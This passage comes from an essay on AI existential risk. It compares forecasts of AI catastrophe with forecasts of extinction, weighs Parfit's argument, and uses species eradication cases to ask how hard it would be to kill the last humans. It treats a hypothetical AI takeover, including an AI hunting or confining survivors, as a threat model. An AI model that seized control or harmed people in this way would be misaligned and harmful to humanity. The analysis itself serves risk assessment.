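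Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. They are not measurements, and Hubinger's post gave no separate figure for a catastrophe with survivors, so readers can't use it to calculate the gap between that risk and the risk of extinction.

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The combined forecast was once 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%, but was later 22%.

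Killing 95% of people would leave about 415 million. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question give a 22% chance that humans would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million. Multiplying the two 22% figures suggests that about 5% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, well below the tournament's 18% and 25%. The calculation is crude, partly because the second question covers disasters of every kind, and an AI might be more likely than most other causes to kill the survivors. Forecasters on a question written by the user lbiii (2024) give a 2% chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, which is between the tournament's two medians.

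### Questions that combine several outcomes

Many well-known estimates can't be used to compare the chances of catastrophe and extinction because they combine extinction with other outcomes. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. A researcher who gave that answer might have meant a 5% chance that everyone dies, or a 1% chance of that and a 4% chance that everyone lives under the permanent control of AI.

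An answer of 5% therefore sets only an upper limit on that person's estimate of the chance of extinction. The wording also seems to affect the answers. Other researchers in the survey, who were asked about the same outcomes but only if they resulted from an inability to control AI, gave a higher median of 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

Public statements are often just as vague. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, but the 25% estimate it gives from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for things going "really, really badly". Paul Christiano wrote that after a permanent loss of control "most people could die", which would leave survivors. Because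 these figures are for different outcomes, averaging them would not give the probability of any particular outcome.

### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for caring about the difference between catastrophe and extinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say that going from peace to 99% dead is worse than going from 99% to 100%. Parfit believed that the deaths of the final 1% made a much greater difference, because the survivors of a 99% war could rebuild, and civilisation might then last as long as the Earth stayed habitable.

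The arithmetic depends on how many people would live in the future. Suppose humanity lasted another million years with a steady population of one billion, each living for 80 years. That would be 12.5 trillion lives, about 1,500 times as many as the 8.2 billion people a 99% catastrophe would kill today. Let V be the number of future lives and p the chance that the survivors never recover. If all lives count equally, the losses are

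from none to 99% dead: 8.2 billion + pV

from 99% to 100% dead: 0.08 billion + (1 − p)V

When V is in the trillions, the final 1% matters more as long as p is below about 50%. So Parfit's conclusion requires survivors to be more likely than not to recover. Luisa Rodriguez's estimates support that assumption for a disaster that ends, but not for one in which an AI keeps hunting the survivors.

V may also be much smaller. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every year after recovering, it would last 100 years on average, and V would be 1.25 billion. The deaths of the first 99% would then be the greater loss even if recovery were certain. With a population of one billion, civilisation would have to last about 650 years on average for the loss of the final 1% to be greater.

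Some philosophers reject the calculation because it counts people who will never exist. On their view, an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. Killing the final 1% of people would then add 83 million deaths to 8.2 billion. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defended such a view in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), arguing that extinction is wrong because of how it affects people already alive.

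Parfit raised a difficulty for such views in the same book. A policy that ruins the climate in 300 years changes who meets whom, and so which people are born. Those people could not have existed without the policy, so it has not made any of them worse off, provided their lives are still worth living. Yet most people think the policy is wrong. Parfit also thought one could accept his conclusion without counting lives, because extinction would end science, art and moral progress.

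Others doubt that the future would be good. If future lives contained more suffering than happiness, a larger V would make survival worse on Parfit's way of counting.

AI raises a further problem for Parfit's comparison, because his survivors control the Earth and can rebuild as they choose, whereas survivors of an AI takeover might never regain control. If an AI permanently kept a few million people alive in a reserve, most of the future Parfit valued could already be lost, and killing those people would add much less to the loss than he supposed.

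## What the cases share and where humans differ

Sceptics about extinction risk from AI point out that humans have never got rid of rats or mosquitoes, while people who worry about it point to the species that humans have destroyed. The strength of either comparison depends on how well we can explain why some species died out and others survived.

### The cases compared

| Case | Intended? | How complete | Eradication condition met or failed | The method as numbers fell |
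|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger pigeon | No | Extinct | Met: killing outpaced breeding | Stayed strong, because the birds still nested together |
| Great auk | No | Extinct | Met: every breeding bird came to a few known islands | Stayed strong, because collectors paid for the last ones |
| Rocky Mountain locust | No | Extinct | Probably met: farms covered its last breeding valleys | Did not depend on numbers |
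| Smallpox | Yes | Gone from nature | Met: teams could detect nearly every case | Strengthened, as teams concentrated on fewer outbreaks |
| Rinderpest | Yes | Gone from nature | Met: herders led vets to the last infected herds | Stayed strong, with local health workers |
| Wild polio | Yes | Two of three types gone | Failed: vaccinators miss some children | Weakened, because the last cases are in the least accessible places |
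| Guinea worm | Yes | 10 human cases in 2025 | Failed: dogs keep the worm circulating | Weakened, because most remaining infections are in dogs |
| Rats on Henderson Island | Yes | About 99.9% killed, then recovered | Failed: some rats did not eat the bait | Stopped after one bait drop |
| Goats on Santiago | Yes | All removed | Met: hunters could find every goat | Weakened: the cost per goat rose from about $52 to over $10,000 |
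| Screwworm in North America | Yes | Cleared, then returned | Failed: flies kept arriving | Strengthened |
| Malaria mosquitoes in cages | Yes | All died out | Met: the gene drive could reach every mosquito | Strengthened |
| Rabbits in Australia | Yes, as pest control | More than 80% killed, then partly recovered | Failed: many escaped infection or survived it | Weakened, as resistance spread |
| Frogs and the chytrid fungus | No | 90 species presumed lost, by a disputed estimate | Met for some species with small ranges | Stayed strong, because other hosts carried the fungus |
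| Christmas Island's native rats | No | Both species extinct | Probably met: black rats carried the parasite to all of them | Stayed strong, because black rats survived infection |

Intention does not separate the successes from the failures. All five unplanned cases ended in extinction, but that is why they are in the table. Hunters, farmers and diseases have reduced many other species without wiping them out, so the table does not show how often such pressure leads to extinction.

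The last column is a better guide. The species usually disappeared if the method stayed as effective, or became more effective, as numbers fell. Some usually survived if it became less effective. There are two exceptions. The goats on Santiago became very expensive to find, but the campaign had enough money to continue. Sterile screwworm flies worked better as wild flies became scarce, but nobody had cleared South America.

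Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that most predators never wipe out their prey because the predators starve when the prey becomes rare, and the prey then recovers. A predator is likely to cause an extinction only if the prey has no evolved defences against it and the predator can live on other food when that prey is scarce. Early human hunters met both conditions in much of the world, since they were new arrivals and ate many kinds of food.

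The second condition also fits several of the cases in the table. Farmers did not depend on locusts for their survival, and black rats kept the parasite alive whether or not any native rats were left. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* (Ladle, Alves-Martins and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar explanation for why fishing crews still pursue the rare Chinese bahaba. The crews earn their living from other fish and take a bahaba whenever they find one.

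### The record since 1500

Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of known bird, mammal, amphibian and reptile extinctions since 1500 (Holmes, Spatz and colleagues, 2019, *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*). Matthews (2026), in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity*, also finds that island species make up 75% of the extinctions in the IUCN's records, and adds that islands had lost many other species before 1500.

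Islands have more than their share of unusual species, so land area exaggerates the difference. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, allow a fairer comparison. They counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) that have died out since 1500, and 76% of them lived only on islands. About 20% of plant and animal species live only on islands. If genera are divided in roughly the same way, the risk for an island genus has been

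(76/20) / (24/80) ≈ 13

times the risk for a mainland one.

The same two biologists also examined 912 species extinctions from the past 500 years, according to Stolte's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (2025). Nearly two-thirds were on islands, and three-quarters of the continental losses were in rivers and lakes, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025). That leaves about 80 of the 912, or fewer than one in ten, on continental dry land, including the passenger pigeon and the Rocky Mountain locust.

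Invasive species such as rats, pigs and goats were the main cause of extinctions on islands, while habitat loss was the main cause on continents. Extinction rates for plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects and their relatives) peaked about 100 years ago and have since fallen. Wiens attributes the fall partly to conservation. Another possible explanation, which Mongabay also mentions, is that people had already reached the most vulnerable places.

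The fall in extinction rates may not last. Most threatened species now live on the mainland and are losing their habitat, and Saban and Wiens found that past extinctions are a poor guide to which groups are in danger today. The record of extinctions is also incomplete. Biologists have formally assessed only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species, and the University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* argues that many extinctions caused by humans go unrecorded. But the missing species are probably mostly obscure ones with small ranges, since people are more likely to notice the loss of a common animal.

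### Whether widespread species ever die out

A large range helps protect a species, and *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* calls range size one of the strongest determinants of extinction risk. Species that can live in many habitats are also safer, partly because they tend to have larger ranges. *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* cites a finding that butterflies with small ranges are three times as likely to die out as those found almost everywhere.

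Widespread species have still died out. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. The woolly mammoth, one of the earlier losses, had ranged from western Europe to North America. Steinhardt, drawing on a 2006 review, concludes that human hunting was probably the main cause of the extinctions on continents, with a changing climate making them worse in some regions. Large mammals breed slowly, so hunting could wipe them out by keeping deaths slightly above births for several thousand years.

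Modern declines can be much quicker. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that 48 mammal species with fewer than 1,000 animals left had lost an average of 95% of their range since 1900.

A large range also seems to protect species much less when the whole world changes at once. In *How predictable are mass extinction events?*, Foster, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained a computer model to predict which groups of fossil sea animals died out, using traits such as range, diet and way of moving. In most periods, range and the number of species in a genus were the best predictors. In the three most recent mass extinctions, which each wiped out 53% to 74% of the genera in the study, neither had a strong influence.

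These were sea animals without technology, so the percentages are weak evidence about people. But what protected them changed as one would expect from a common cause. A widespread species is fairly safe from hunters, rats and most diseases, but less safe from a change in the atmosphere or oceans.

### "Humans have not wiped out rats"

A sceptical reader of the magazine The Argument, commenting on a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that intelligence evidently does not give one species the power to eliminate another. People are far more intelligent than the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* and would be much better off without it, the reader says, yet they are nowhere close to eliminating it. The reader says the same is true of rats.

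This argument relies on the assumption that humans cannot do anything they have not done. Ladle and colleagues divide the capacity to save a species into willingness, knowledge and resources, and the capacity to destroy one can be divided the same way. Nobody has tried to eradicate rats worldwide, and the cost alone would probably rule it out. The campaign on Ilha do Meio cost $3,300 per hectare. At that rate, treating the world's 13 billion hectares of ice-free land would cost about $43 trillion, more than a third of annual world output.

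Consent is a separate obstacle. Holmes and colleagues identified 292 important islands where removing invasive mammals was technically feasible, judging by the island sizes and human populations in earlier successful campaigns. They then sent questionnaires to 116 conservation practitioners, asking whether social and political conditions would allow a project to start by 2030. They concluded that projects could start by then on 169 of the islands but were unlikely to get permission on the other 123, or 42%.

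Some failures do show a lack of ability. On Henderson Island the charity wanted every rat dead, had paid for the operation and had no residents to persuade, but it still missed some. Polio campaigns have had money and broad international support for decades, but symptomless infections would make the last cases hard to find even in a peaceful country. Nobody has shown that any existing method could clear a continent of rats, even with $43 trillion to spend.

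The ability to wipe out a species also changes over time. Humans lived with smallpox for thousands of years before eradicating it by 1980, so someone in 1900 who concluded from that history that humans would never eradicate a disease would have been wrong. Sterile flies and Judas goats worked because people understood how the animals behaved and found a way to use that, not simply because the efforts were larger.

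Humans are far more intelligent than rats, but that has not been enough on its own to eradicate them. Successful eradications on islands also took a method suited to the animal and people willing to continue until none were left. Other readers of The Argument were therefore too quick to reply that a superintelligence would be so far ahead of humans that intelligence would decide the outcome.

An AI that had taken control of the world would not need anyone's permission, and might have far more resources than a conservation charity. It is less clear that it would want to kill the last survivors. People tolerate most rats because killing the last ones is not worth the trouble, though surviving humans, unlike rats, could build a rival. So the failure to eradicate rats is decent evidence that the last survivors of any species are hard to reach, but poor evidence that reaching them is impossible.

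### What makes people harder or easier to eliminate

Humans also differ from rats as targets. *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* links past extinctions to small ranges, specialised ways of life, large bodies and slow reproduction. Brown rats have none of these traits. Humans are also widespread generalists, but they have large bodies and reproduce slowly.

| Human trait | Effect on killing most people | Effect on killing the last ones |
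|---|---|---|
| Worldwide range | Harder | Much harder, unless the threat reaches everywhere |
| Planning and tools | Harder, if there is warning | Harder, because people can hide, store food and change tactics |
| Cooperation | Harder | Mixed, because groups support each other but are easier to find |
| Slow reproduction | Almost none | Easier, because losses take decades to replace |
| Large bodies and visible settlements | Little | Easier, because people need food, shelter and usually fields |
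| Dependence on farms and supply chains | Much easier | Little for people who already feed themselves |

Rats reproduce much faster than humans. If the rats on Henderson could keep up the pace of their recovery for a year, they would multiply about 26-fold. A hunter would then have to remove 96% of them every year to hold their numbers steady, compared with about 2% for humans.

Large body size raises the risk of extinction less for humans than for most big animals. Large species die out more often partly because they usually live at low densities, so their populations are small. Humans are an exception, with a population of 8.3 billion. But if a catastrophe killed nearly everyone, the survivors would be few and slow to reproduce.

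Dependence on supply chains, by contrast, makes it easier to kill billions of people, because a city cut off from food deliveries would be in serious trouble within weeks. But it doesn't make a family that grows its own food much easier to kill. Habits can matter as much as supplies for survival, as the Franklin expedition found in the Arctic.

Cooperation is probably the hardest trait to assess. People can warn others who have never seen a threat, but they also seek company, and the same habit in goats led hunters to the last ones on Santiago. A person living alone in a forest by hunting might be hard to find but would leave no descendants.

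History also suggests that killing everyone is disproportionately harder than killing many people. Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which puts the chance of such an event at about 2% a year. Events that killed 10% were about ten times rarer. If that pattern continued to 100%, the chance of extinction would be 0.02% a year, and we would expect about 60 extinctions in the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. There have been none. This evidence is limited because nobody would be alive to notice an extinction and the rates come from recent centuries, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the last survivors of ordinary wars, famines and epidemics are much harder to kill than the rest.

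### From the species that humans destroyed

The opposite inference starts from human power over animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* holds that humans dominate other animals, and have driven some extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. It predicts that humans will lose control over the future if something with better abilities appears, and that AI will be that something. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

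Even if every step is right, the conclusion is that humans lose control, not that they go extinct. Gorillas have little control over their own future, but they are still alive, as are most of the species that humans dominate. The 912 recorded extinctions are about 0.6% of the 163,000 species the IUCN has assessed.

The share of species that die out when a much more capable one arrives depends heavily on which species one counts. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collected estimates of this share, including some for the loss of large animals after humans reached new lands. The estimates ranged from zero to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.7%, but their weighted geometric mean, which is less affected by the few high estimates, was only 0.5%. Humans resemble the large animals in size and breeding rate but are far more numerous and widespread than most of them were,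 so it is hard to say which figure should apply to humans.

Intelligence may not be what gave humans power over other species. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them, and another that human power comes more from shared culture than from individual minds. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a sample of one, and questions whether chimpanzees have any such power over the leopards they live alongside. These are good reasons to doubt a general law that more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones. They are less reassuring about AI, which could share knowledge between copies much faster than people can.

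Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that less intelligent species have also destroyed more intelligent ones. Their example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, which may have changed the atmosphere enough to help cause a mass extinction. They use this to argue against fear of a superior mind, but the plants had no hostile intentions, so the example also supports the worry about extinction as a side effect.

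According to Richards and colleagues, one species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argued in 2023 that AI did none of these, partly because it still depended on humans. They expected AI and humans to develop a relationship that benefits both, which *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* also lists as a possible outcome. But they accept that a fully automated economy could change this. AI would then be less like a predator that depends on one kind of prey and more like the early human hunters, who had other things to eat.

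*A response to the Richards et al* gives the example of rhinos, which humans have driven close to extinction without any particular malice. The example is mixed, because poachers kill rhinos deliberately for their horns while other people spend a good deal of money protecting them. Humans now try to protect many other species too, and Mongabay cites a review of 665 conservation trials, two-thirds of which helped or at least slowed a decline. So a dominant species can decide to spare others. But people do this because they value those species, and the animal record doesn't show whether an AI would value people.

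One reader of Freitas-Groff's work suggested that the closest comparison may be with other human species, which were intelligent, used tools and competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food. Freitas-Groff replied that, of about 18 other species in the genus, *Homo sapiens* may have caused the extinction of only one, the Neanderthals, and thought the evidence too unclear to use.

The figure of one in 18 is probably too low. Most of the 18 died out long before they could have met *Homo sapiens*, so they should not count as having survived contact with us. Neanderthals and several other human species were still alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, and none of them exists today as a separate species. Climate change may explain some of these losses, and interbreeding explains part of the Neanderthals' disappearance, since many living people carry their DNA. The Neanderthals might also have died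 out simply because there were so few of them, which is not a danger for 8.3 billion people.
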